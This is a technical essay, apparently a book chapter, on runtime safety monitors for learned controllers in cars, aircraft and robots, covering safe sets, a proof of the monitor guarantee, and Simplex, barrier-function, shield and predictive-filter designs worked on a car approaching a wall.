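Simulation could supply rare situations much faster than driving. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Gleirscher, 2016) reproduces a message to Koopman from Les Chambers, who had worked on control systems for chemical reactors. Chambers argued that a simulator could expose a car's sensors overnight to a few hundred years' worth of pedestrians, buses and paper bags, and suggested using film special effects to make them realistic. Simulation is a good way to find faults but a weaker way to establish a very low failure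 rate, because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, the doubt moves from the number of tests to the test equipment and the rule that decides whether each run passed. For example, a network that fails in slight haze could pass in a simulator that renders haze slightly wrong.

The most promising reply is to start with better evidence. Rushby sets out the reasoning, which he credits to Strigini, Littlewood and others at City University in London. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults, and *f* the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour. The probability of surviving *n* hours is

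*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the hours increase. If strict development and review justify setting *p* at 0.9, the software has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, however long it runs. One aircraft type in ten might still have a fault, so Rushby also wants the second term to stay well above zero. He reports that it does, even under the worst-case assumption about *f*, if the fleet has already completed about a tenth of the total hours without failure.

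It is still impractical to fly 100 million hours before certification, but an airline doesn't need to be confident about a billion hours of flight on the first day. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, and flight tests can support a prediction for their first six months. Experience from those months can then support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. If each stage multiplies the total hours by ten, four stages take the total from 100,000 hours to a billion. If a fault appears, the operators can ground the fleet and repair it, as happened with the Boeing 787.

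Staging doesn't remove the risk, and the first passengers bear more of it than later ones. Strigini mentions the ethics of shifting risk between present and future users as a separate question. The method also requires the software to stay essentially the same between stages, which weekly retraining would prevent.

The bigger difficulty for a learned controller is justifying a high *p*. Hardly anyone would give a camera network a 90 percent chance of having no dangerous faults. If *p* is close to zero, the formula reduces to (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the testers gain nothing from including *p*. Zhao and colleagues developed a conservative Bayesian method for combining prior knowledge with road tests, but its advantages depend on a design that justifies strong confidence in the car's safety before road testing begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) attaches the same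 condition to its results.

A monitor might satisfy that condition. Rushby proposes one for this purpose because a high value of *p* could be believable for a simple monitor even if it never is for the controller. In a 1993 paper about ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini had already recommended that engineers put safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and keep safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system.

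## What an operating envelope is and what a monitor guarantees

Confidence that a monitor works is useful only if a working monitor keeps the system safe. Under certain premises, engineers can prove in a few lines that it does. The proof depends on distinguishing two easily confused sets of states: those the system is permitted to be in, and the smaller set from which it can stay within permitted states.

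### Permitted states and doomed states

The operating envelope is the larger set. Designers usually write it as one or more inequalities. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The state consists of both aircraft's positions and velocities, and the envelope is every state in which they are at least 30 metres apart. For the car approaching the wall, the inequality is that the distance to the wall is zero or more, if stopping exactly at the wall counts as safe.

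Suppose the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and cannot steer. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs *v*²/(2 × 8) = *v*²/16 metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25 metres.

| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Inside the envelope? | Result of full braking from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Yes | The car stops 5 m short |
| 25 m | Yes | The car stops exactly at the wall |
| 24 m | Yes | The car hits the wall at 4 m/s |
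| 10 m | Yes | The car hits the wall at 15.5 m/s |
| 2 m | Yes | The car hits the wall at 19.2 m/s |

A car 24 metres from the wall has broken no rule, but it will hit the wall whatever its controller does. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that appears to break no rule now can make a later disaster unavoidable.

A monitor that enforces only the edge of the envelope therefore acts too late. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and blocks a request only if the car would reach the wall before the next check. At 20 m/s the car covers two metres between checks, so the monitor does nothing until the wall is about two metres away. Full braking then slows the car by less than 1 m/s before impact.

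The terminology makes this mistake easier to make. Hobbs and colleagues call the permitted states the "constraint set", and at one point they use "operating envelope" for the smaller, safe set. An engineer told to "enforce the envelope" should ask which set the writer meant.

### Once in, always in

The monitor should enforce the *safe set*, which consists of the states inside the envelope from which the fallback can keep the system inside the envelope permanently. The defining property of this set is *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it while that controller is running. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of a system together with its controller and has no meaning for the plant alone.

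For the car, the fallback is full braking and the safe set is every state in which the distance *d* is at least *v*²/16. One can check the invariance directly. Call *d* − *v*²/16 the margin, which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop beginning now. If the car brakes fully for *t* seconds, it travels *vt* − 4*t*² metres and slows to *v* − 8*t*. Its new margin is

(*d* − *vt* + 4*t*²) − (*v* − 8*t*)²/16 = *d* − *v*²/16.

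Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so a car that starts braking with a margin of zero or more keeps that margin until it stops, and then remains stationary.

A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set, whichever controller supplies that action. The largest control-invariant set inside the envelope is the *viability kernel*. It contains every state from which some strategy could keep the system inside the envelope, so no monitor can keep the system there once it has left the kernel. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) sets out that every safe set lies within the kernel.

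Full braking stops the car soonest, so here the safe set and the viability kernel are the same. They differ if the fallback is gentler. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, or 50 metres at 20 m/s. A car 30 metres away at that speed would still be in the kernel, but this fallback could not stop it in time. The monitor would have to intervene 25 metres earlier than one with full braking, so a better fallback gives the controller more freedom.

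For most machines the kernel is much harder to find than *v*²/16. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes it for a model car on a race track in an area of six metres by four. The car's state has five variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. The envelope requires a speed of at least 0.1 m/s, so the car may not stop, and the kernel consists of the states from which it can keep driving without leaving the track. At higher speeds the kernel shrinks away from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to slow down or turn.

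Their method solves the problem on a grid of states, which grows very quickly with the number of state variables. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) puts the practical limit at about six continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to find a smaller invariant set with a known control law. A monitor that uses the smaller set is just as safe, but it will refuse some harmless requests.

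### Where the envelope ends and the operating conditions begin

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that engineers designed a system to work in. Hsu and colleagues quote a standard that includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. For the car, the domain might be dry roads in daylight.

The monitor can enforce the envelope, but it can't control the road conditions that its calculation assumes. It can keep the car from going too fast for the distance that remains, assuming the tyres can brake at 8 m/s², as they do on a dry road. A car barely moving on ice, 200 metres from the wall, is inside its envelope but outside its design domain. It may be in no danger, but nobody has shown that the monitor's calculation is correct on ice.

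Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer a common complaint, that people who offer safety guarantees are promising "absolute safety". In their view, a guarantee establishes the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a specified class of failures. Whether those conditions hold on a given road is a separate and usually harder question.

### Ten checks a second

Let the monitor check the car every 0.1 seconds. It receives the distance *d*, the speed *v* and the acceleration *a* that the controller requests, and predicts the state at the next check:

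new speed = *v* + 0.1*a*

new distance = *d* − 0.1*v* − 0.005*a*

If the new distance is at least the new speed squared divided by 16, the monitor passes the request. Otherwise the car brakes fully until the next check.

| Present state | Request | Predicted state | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 20 m/s | +3 m/s² | 27.985 m, 20.3 m/s | 25.76 m | Allow |
| 27.985 m, 20.3 m/s | +3 m/s² | 25.94 m, 20.6 m/s | 26.52 m | Refuse and brake |
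| 27.985 m, 20.3 m/s | Hold speed | 25.955 m, 20.3 m/s | 25.76 m | Allow |

The controller commands acceleration towards the wall, and the monitor allows it because the car could still stop afterwards. A second identical command would leave the car 58 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop, so the monitor brakes instead. The car slows to 19.5 m/s, 25.995 metres from the wall, with the same 2.23-metre margin as before braking.

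The last two rows start from the same state but end in different decisions because the monitor judges the state and action together. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines a "viable set" as the state-action pairs that lead into the viability kernel, and notes that choosing only such pairs is necessary and sufficient for safety.

The monitor tests the predicted state because checking only the present one can allow a crash. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 25.1 metres from the wall, is in the safe set with 10 centimetres to spare, so a monitor that checked only the present state would pass a request for +3 m/s². At the next check the car would be 23.085 metres from the wall, travelling at 20.3 m/s. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the wall at about 6.5 m/s.

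The prediction covers only the moments when the monitor checks, and both Wang and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues warn that a real system must also be safe between checks. The car only moves forward, so if it has not reached the wall by the end of an interval, it did not reach it earlier in the interval. But a drone flying at 20 m/s could hit a cable between two checks even though its positions at both checks, one on each side of the cable, are inside its envelope.

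### The guarantee and its proof

Write *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that the plant reaches at the next check if it is now in state *x* and takes action *u*. Let *S* be the safe set and *b*(*x*) the fallback's action in state *x*. The monitor follows one rule:

apply *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*; otherwise apply *b*(*x*).

The monitor guarantees that a system that starts in *S* will be in *S* at every later check, whatever the controller requests. Since *S* lies inside the envelope, the system will be inside the envelope at those checks too.

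The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start by assumption, so we need to show that if it is true at any one check, it is also true at the next. Suppose the system is in *S* at some check, and the controller requests *u*.

- If the monitor passes the request, the next state is *f*(*x*, *u*). The monitor passed it only because that state is in *S*.
- If the monitor refuses, the next state is *f*(*x*, *b*(*x*)). That state is in *S* because *S* is forward invariant under the fallback.

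In either case the system is in *S* at the next check, and the same argument then applies to the check after that.

Hobbs and colleagues justify their simplest monitoring algorithm with these two observations, and Wang and colleagues give the same rule. The reasoning is similar for monitors that make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe instead of switching to the fallback.

Checking only a tenth of a second ahead can keep the car safe indefinitely, because being in *S* already means that the car can avoid the wall indefinitely. A car in *S* has a way of stopping before the wall, and each check makes sure that the next action leaves it able to stop. Hsu and colleagues point out that the monitor may never apply the fallback, and may only preserve the option of using it later.

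Hsu and colleagues prove a more general theorem that allows for disturbances and for incomplete knowledge of the state. The proof has the same structure, but with disturbances the monitor passes a request only if the next state is in *S* for every disturbance within a stated range, and the fallback has to keep the system in *S* under all of them. If the car's full braking could be anything from 7 to 8 m/s², the monitor would have to use 7 and allow 28.6 metres instead of 25 for stopping from 20 m/s.

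### Random, faulty and hostile requests

The proof does not depend on how the controller chose *u*. The guarantee holds for every sequence of requests, so it covers a planner that picks actions at random and a controller that is still learning. Hsu and colleagues state their theorem for all possible "task policies", their term for controllers.

A faulty controller may freeze, request an acceleration of 500 m/s², or send something that is not a number. Hobbs and colleagues describe *clamping*, which replaces an impossible request with the nearest one the machine can carry out. The monitor can then check the clamped request like any other. If there is no usable request, the monitor can treat this as a refusal and brake.

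The hardest test is a hostile controller, designed with knowledge of the monitor's rule to make the car hit the wall. Suppose it requests +3 m/s² at every check, starting 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The monitor allows the first request, then brakes for six intervals, until the car has slowed to 15.5 m/s and has just enough margin for one more interval of acceleration. After that interval, the monitor brakes until the car stops about 8 centimetres from the wall. The controller then nudges the car forward three more times, leaving it stopped 1.6 centimetres from the wall, where the monitor refuses every further request.

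The monitor's guarantee does not depend on the controller, which is valuable because many learning methods provide no assurance of their own. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with different ways of building a learning controller. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error without a model of the plant.

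The proof also does not require the monitor to be deterministic, but it does require that the monitor never pass a request that leads out of *S*. Under Hsu and colleagues' definition, every request the monitor approves must be safe, but it may refuse safe requests too. A monitor that randomly refused half of all safe requests would keep the car off the wall just as well. A deterministic monitor that used the wrong stopping distance would make the same mistake every time. Determinism is useful because it makes a monitor easier to test and analyse, but the guarantee comes from the monitor being correct.

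### The five premises

The theorem is a mathematical statement about *f*, *S* and *b*. To apply it to a real car, an engineer needs five premises, each supporting a particular step of the proof.

1. The requirement is enforceable. Someone can write it as a set of states, so that a system which stays in the set has met the requirement. "Don't touch the wall" qualifies. If the set is the wrong one, the proof still works, but it proves something that nobody wanted.
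2. The monitor knows the state. It calculates *f*(*x*, *u*) from the *x* that its sensors report. If they report 30 metres when the wall is 24 metres away, the monitor approves actions for a car that is somewhere else.
3. The monitor's model covers what happens. The plant's next state has to be the one that *f* predicts, or at least within the range that the model allows for. Hobbs and colleagues write that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid.
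4. A fallback exists from every state that the monitor allows. The case in which the monitor refuses depends entirely on this. It also has to be true of the starting state, since a monitor that someone switches on at 20 m/s and 10 metres from the wall has no safe action to choose.
5. The monitor and the fallback work, on time, and nothing can alter or bypass them. The action that reaches the brakes has to be the one that the monitor selected, and it has to reach them before the interval begins.

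Hobbs and colleagues' strong claim for runtime assurance holds only if the monitoring mechanism's output is verifiably safe. In practice, meeting that condition means satisfying the five premises. The premises require almost nothing of the controller's quality, but the controller must be unable to bypass the monitor.

If a premise fails, the theorem no longer applies, but a good controller may still brake in time to avoid a crash. The monitor can also make matters worse. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system had to consider that a failed navigation unit might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so they added checks that the components it relies on are working.

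Designers sometimes break a premise deliberately. The F-16 system was required to let the pilot turn it off and not to activate during landings or aerial refuelling. A landing brings the aircraft towards the ground, which a collision monitor would otherwise act to prevent. While the system is turned off or kept from activating, it does not bound the aircraft's behaviour, and safety depends on the pilot.

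### Safe and useless

The guarantee bounds the states that the system reaches but not how well the system does its job, so a monitor that refused every request would still satisfy the theorem.

Hsu and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to find some safe set. A robot that is standing still and touching nothing can remain safe by never moving, though they note that some customers may return it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

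In principle, a monitor need not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that if it enforces the whole viability kernel and overrides only the actions that would take the system outside it, the controller can still choose the best behaviour compatible with safety. They add that such a monitor is unattainable for most robots of practical interest. Even with a perfect monitor, the controller may not find that best behaviour, as with the car that stays 1.6 centimetres from a wall.

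The guarantee also covers only the written requirement. Full braking keeps the car off the wall, but the envelope in the example doesn't account for a lorry behind the car. Hobbs and colleagues use *innocuity* to mean that a component has no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system. The F-16 programme ranked this above the monitor's main purpose. Its requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions.

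In 1995, engineers ran a study to decide what counted as interference. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, the engineers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground. If the system took over within those 1.5 seconds, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the intervention was not a nuisance.

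Usefulness also mattered for safety. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

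## The main designs: switching, filtering and shielding

The monitor passes a request only if it leads to a state in the safe set. Engineers must still decide how to find that set and which action should replace a refused request. Five designs differ in how they do this and in how much of the calculation they leave until the machine is moving. A calculation done in advance can take weeks, but one done while the machine is moving may have to finish in milliseconds.

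The designs can be compared at one moment in the car's approach to the wall. The car is 27.985 metres from the wall, travelling at 20.3 m/s, and the controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². That would leave the car with 58 centimetres less than it needs to stop, so any correct monitor has to change the request.

### Simplex

Simplex, the oldest of the five designs, was designed to let factories and military systems install new software without stopping, not with machine learning in mind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department whose process improvement never reached the plant because the line manager didn't want another change to the control code. The last attempt had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

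Backup computers did not solve this problem. If three computers run the same software and vote on each output, upgrading one has no effect, because the other two outvote it. Upgrading two lets them outvote the third even when the new software has a bug. Sha and his colleagues therefore allowed the old and new software to produce different outputs, as long as both kept the plant within its permitted states. They compared this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

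Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a computer balancing an upright pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked. The team reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) presented the idea more generally. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

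In a Simplex system, engineers verify the fallback and calculate the safe set beforehand, so during operation the monitor only has to apply its rule at each check. The car's monitor is of this type, and it overrides the request for +3 m/s² with full braking, at −8 m/s². The engineers have to trust the fallback, the monitor and the model of the plant, but not the controller.

If the state has too many variables for anyone to calculate the set, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation and check that the simulated path stays in the envelope and ends somewhere safe. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system does this with a single manoeuvre, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues mention a related system that considers nine manoeuvres for avoiding other aircraft.

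Some switching rules need very little mathematics. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) designed one for a rover that must never run out of power. The fallback drives the rover back to the last power station, using no more energy than it has spent since leaving, so the monitor must switch to the fallback before the remaining charge falls below that amount. The rover has separate programs for choosing destinations and for steering, and both must switch together because only the steering fallback keeps to that energy limit.

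### When to switch back

If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a bad controller immediately causes the danger again. The car then alternates between accelerating and braking, which engineers call *chatter*. Chatter is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the brakes. The alternative is to *latch* the fallback, keeping it in control until the system meets a separate condition for release. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and some systems wait for a person to reset them.

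Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used both an automatic and a human release on real hardware. They began with a pendulum, like Sha's group thirty years earlier, but a small neural network now did the balancing. The monitor summarised the pendulum's angles and angular speeds, *x*, in one number,

*x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *P* is a matrix that the engineers calculated in advance. The number is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover it. The monitor switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the network only when the number had fallen to 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough to make the network lose control, the fallback steadied it and the network then resumed.

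The monitor calculated this number in less than 0.4 microseconds. Sending the state to the network and receiving its command took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond limit. To save time, the monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of its predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, as it did for the car. They add that the problem this could cause never arose in their experiments, and that their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The pendulum experiment is good evidence that switching is fast enough on real hardware, but the proof does not cover this setup.

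Their second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. As it approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor's limits slowed the rover, and it still reached the end of the corridor.

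Nesti and colleagues set the distances for these limits by experiment. They kept the side distances small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe partly because the network normally never commanded more than 1 m/s. Safety at the sides therefore depended partly on the network's behaviour, a dependence that a monitor is supposed to remove.

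### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying a fallback can be as hard as verifying the controller, especially if the fallback is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback. The monitor always holds a complete plan that it has already checked, and replaces that plan only with another one that passes the check.

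1. The controller requests an action.
2. A backup planner, which nobody has verified, writes a plan that starts with that action and is meant to end safely.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe for good, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first action of the stored plan, and the monitor keeps the rest.

A plan is safe for good if the system stays inside its envelope throughout the plan and would still do so if it repeated the last action forever. For the car, "accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop and hold the brakes" is such a plan when the wall is 30 metres away and the speed is 20 m/s. The monitor stores the plan and the car accelerates. When the wall is 27.985 metres away, the controller outputs "accelerate" again. Another plan of the same kind would now take the car 58 centimetres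 into the wall, so the monitor rejects it and follows the stored plan, in which the next step is full braking. The monitor would also have rejected a plan from the backup planner to accelerate and then coast.

Engineers prepare very little beforehand beyond one safe plan for the starting state. They have to trust the model and the monitor's check, but they don't have to trust the controller or the backup planner. If a check is slow, the monitor can safely abandon it and continue with the stored plan.

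Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. They limited the computation available to the controller and the backup planner so that both sometimes produced unsafe commands. With seven robots, the backup planner produced crossing paths for two of them at the eleventh step, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between robots was 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

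In the F-16 study, simulated aircraft flew towards one another from points on a circle, and the backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of the networks had considered only two aircraft, so using them for larger groups was likely to make them fail. The required separation was 1,500 feet, and less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

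| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex changed the courses only enough to maintain the required separation. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

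The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables between them, far more than the six or so for which engineers can calculate a safe set on a grid. The monitor only had to follow one path through that set, so it didn't need the whole set. At the end of each plan, it checked that the aircraft were flying nearly level and that every pair had been moving apart for several seconds. If two aircraft are moving apart and both hold a straight course at constant speed, they will never approach each other again.

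The computing load is still considerable. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, a single program simulating all 15 aircraft in turn could predict only about seven seconds of flight for each in every two-second cycle, so longer plans would need faster code or more processors. The study used the same flight model to move the aircraft and to predict their paths, so it did not test what happens when the prediction is wrong.

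### Control barrier functions

Both kinds of Simplex discard a refused request completely. A *control barrier function* lets the monitor change the request as little as possible. Engineers begin with a function *h* of the state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, *h* is the margin *d* − *v*²/16. The monitor then limits how fast *h* may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

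The engineers choose the positive constant α. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, so does its permitted rate of decrease, so *h* never becomes negative. In the fastest permitted case, *h* shrinks as e^(−α*t*), which approaches zero without reaching it.

For plants whose motion depends on the action in a simple way, d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the monitor's calculation as an optimisation:

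choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ(*F*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

Here *u*ᵣ is the requested action, *u* must be an action the machine can carry out, and ∇*h* describes how *h* changes with each state variable. The result is the permitted action closest to the request. The problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly.

The car has only one action, its acceleration *a*, so the answer fits on one line. The distance falls at a rate of *v*, and *v*²/16 changes at a rate of *va*/8. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −*v*(1 + *a*/8), and the inequality becomes

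*a* ≤ 8(α*h*/*v* − 1).

The table shows the acceleration that the monitor applies when the controller requests +3 m/s².

| α (per second) | 30 m from the wall, 20 m/s | 27.985 m from the wall, 20.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 m/s² | −7.1 m/s² |
| 4 | 0 | −4.5 m/s² |
| 9 | +3.0 m/s² | −0.1 m/s² |

A small α makes the monitor start braking early, and a large one lets it brake later. Simplex would apply −8 in the second state, so even the most cautious of these settings is gentler. A cautious setting also gives the controller less freedom, since at 30 metres Simplex would have allowed the acceleration that α = 1 turns into hard braking. α also has an upper limit, because the inequality assumes continuous correction. If the monitor updates ten times a second, an α above about 10 could let the car use up its margin between two updates.

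The monitor needs no fallback controller, but engineers have to trust *h*, the model and the program that solves the optimisation. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation may have no solution if the safety constraint conflicts with the machine's limits. If the car's designer had assumed that the brakes could slow it at 10 m/s², the inequality would require an acceleration of −10 m/s² at the edge of the supposed safe set, but the real brakes can only produce −8 m/s².

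The nearest safe action may also be a poor one. A robot whose target lies directly behind a pillar can drive up to the pillar and stop, because the safe action nearest to "straight ahead" is to stand still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, and also systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit. None of these behaviours breaks the safety guarantee, but the controller may never finish its task.

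Finding a suitable barrier function *h* is the hard part. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes this search as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Engineers usually restrict the search to functions of a convenient form and accept a smaller safe set.

### Shields

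The designer of a *shield* does the hard computation in advance, treating safety as a game against the environment. The designer builds a finite model of the plant, lists every move the environment can make, and calculates which actions are safe against all of them.

Suppose the road is divided into cells, with 0 to 12 free cells between the car and the wall. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per turn, which makes 52 states. On each turn, the controller chooses a new speed within one of the current speed, and the car moves that many cells. The road may be slippery on any turn, which makes a moving car slide one cell further. The controller loses if the car's move, including any slide, is longer than the number of free cells.

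The designer works backwards from the crashes. At speed 2, the car can slow to 1 at best, which may carry it two cells, so it needs at least two free cells. At speed 3, it can slow to 2, which may carry it three cells, so it needs at least three. In the five states with too few free cells, the car may crash immediately whatever it does.

On the second pass, the designer looks for states from which the car can't be sure of avoiding those five. From speed 3 with three or four free cells, a car that slows to 2 and slides ends up at speed 2 with zero or one free cells. Both of those states are already lost, so the two speed-3 states are lost too. A third pass finds no more lost states, so the game is solved and the remaining 45 states are safe. The shield is a table of the speeds the controller may choose next.

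| Present speed | 0–1 free cells | 2–4 free cells | 5–8 free cells | 9–12 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Lost | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Lost | Lost | 2 | 2 or 3 |

During operation, the monitor only has to look up the current state in the table. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of using the table. A *pre-shield* gives the controller the list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is not on the list. Either can operate while the controller is still learning. Engineers have to trust the finite model and the software that solved the game. The model must include everything the environment might do, so the table would be wrong if the real car could slide two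 cells.

The table allows every action that is safe in the model, so no other monitor based on the same model could safely leave the controller more freedom. But the table grows quickly as cars are added. Two such cars have 52² = 2,704 joint states, and four have more than seven million. Könighofer and colleagues report that large environments require long computations and enormous tables, and that the table cannot be calculated in advance if the environment is partly unknown. For systems with continuous states, no algorithm can calculate the most permissive monitor in every case.

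One remedy is to analyse only the next few steps while the controller waits to make its next decision. Nobody can say in advance how long this analysis will take, so it suits a machine that can safely pause, unlike a car travelling at 20 m/s. Another variant, the *probabilistic shield*, blocks an action only if its calculated risk is too high.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* plans a whole trajectory in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger published one for learning-based control in 2021, seven years after Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied barrier functions to adaptive cruise control; *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites both papers. The filter looks for a plan of *N* actions, *u*₀ to *u*₍*N*−1₎, whose first action is as close as possible to the request:

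minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*ᵣ‖² subject to *x*₍*k*+1₎ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), every *x*ₖ in the envelope, and *x*_N in *T*

The *terminal set* *T* is a small set of states in which the system can remain safely forever. Engineers find it in advance, which is much easier than finding the full safe set. A car stopped in front of the wall is in such a set, as is an aircraft circling in clear air. The machine applies only the first action of each plan and then plans again. If the filter finds no new plan in time, the machine can follow the rest of the previous plan, as in Black-Box Simplex.

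At 27.985 metres from the wall and 20.3 m/s, the filter replaces the controller's request for +3 m/s² with about +0.77. The car can accelerate at that rate for a tenth of a second, then brake fully and stop at the wall. This is the smallest correction that a monitor checking ten times a second could safely make, and it leaves no margin for error. If the controller keeps requesting acceleration, the filter has to brake almost fully on the next cycle.

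The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. Stopping from 20.3 m/s takes more than 2.5 seconds, so a filter that planned only two seconds ahead would find no acceptable plan, even though the car is safe. Longer plans let the filter accept more states but take more computing, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors. A larger terminal set would allow a shorter plan, but engineers would have to calculate the set beforehand.

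Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that combined this sort of planning with a switch. The spacecraft had to stay at least half a kilometre from another one. In each one-second cycle, an optimiser looked for an escape path to an orbit that would maintain this distance without further thrust. The monitor passed the controller's request only if such a path existed from the next state. Otherwise, it flew the planned escape path.

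Engineers have to trust the model, the terminal set and the check that a plan meets the constraints. Mehmood and colleagues criticise methods that depend on live optimisation, because a solver can fail at a critical moment. This objection is strong against a filter with no fallback, but much weaker against one that keeps its last valid plan.

### What is practical

| Design | How it intervenes | Computing during operation | Size of system | Freedom left to the controller |
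|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Abruptly | Very little with a stored safe set | Small if engineers must calculate the set | Limited by what the fallback can recover from |
| Black-Box Simplex | Abruptly | Simulation of a whole plan | 240 variables in the F-16 study | Depends on the quality of the backup planner |
| Control barrier function | Gradually, if α is small enough | A small optimisation | Potentially large, but *h* is hard to find | Depends on *h* and α |
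| Shield | Abruptly, or by restricting the choice | A table lookup | Small finite models | Every safe action in the model |
| Predictive safety filter | With the smallest correction, often late | An optimisation over a whole trajectory | Limited by what the solver can finish in time | Depends on the length of the plan and the terminal set |

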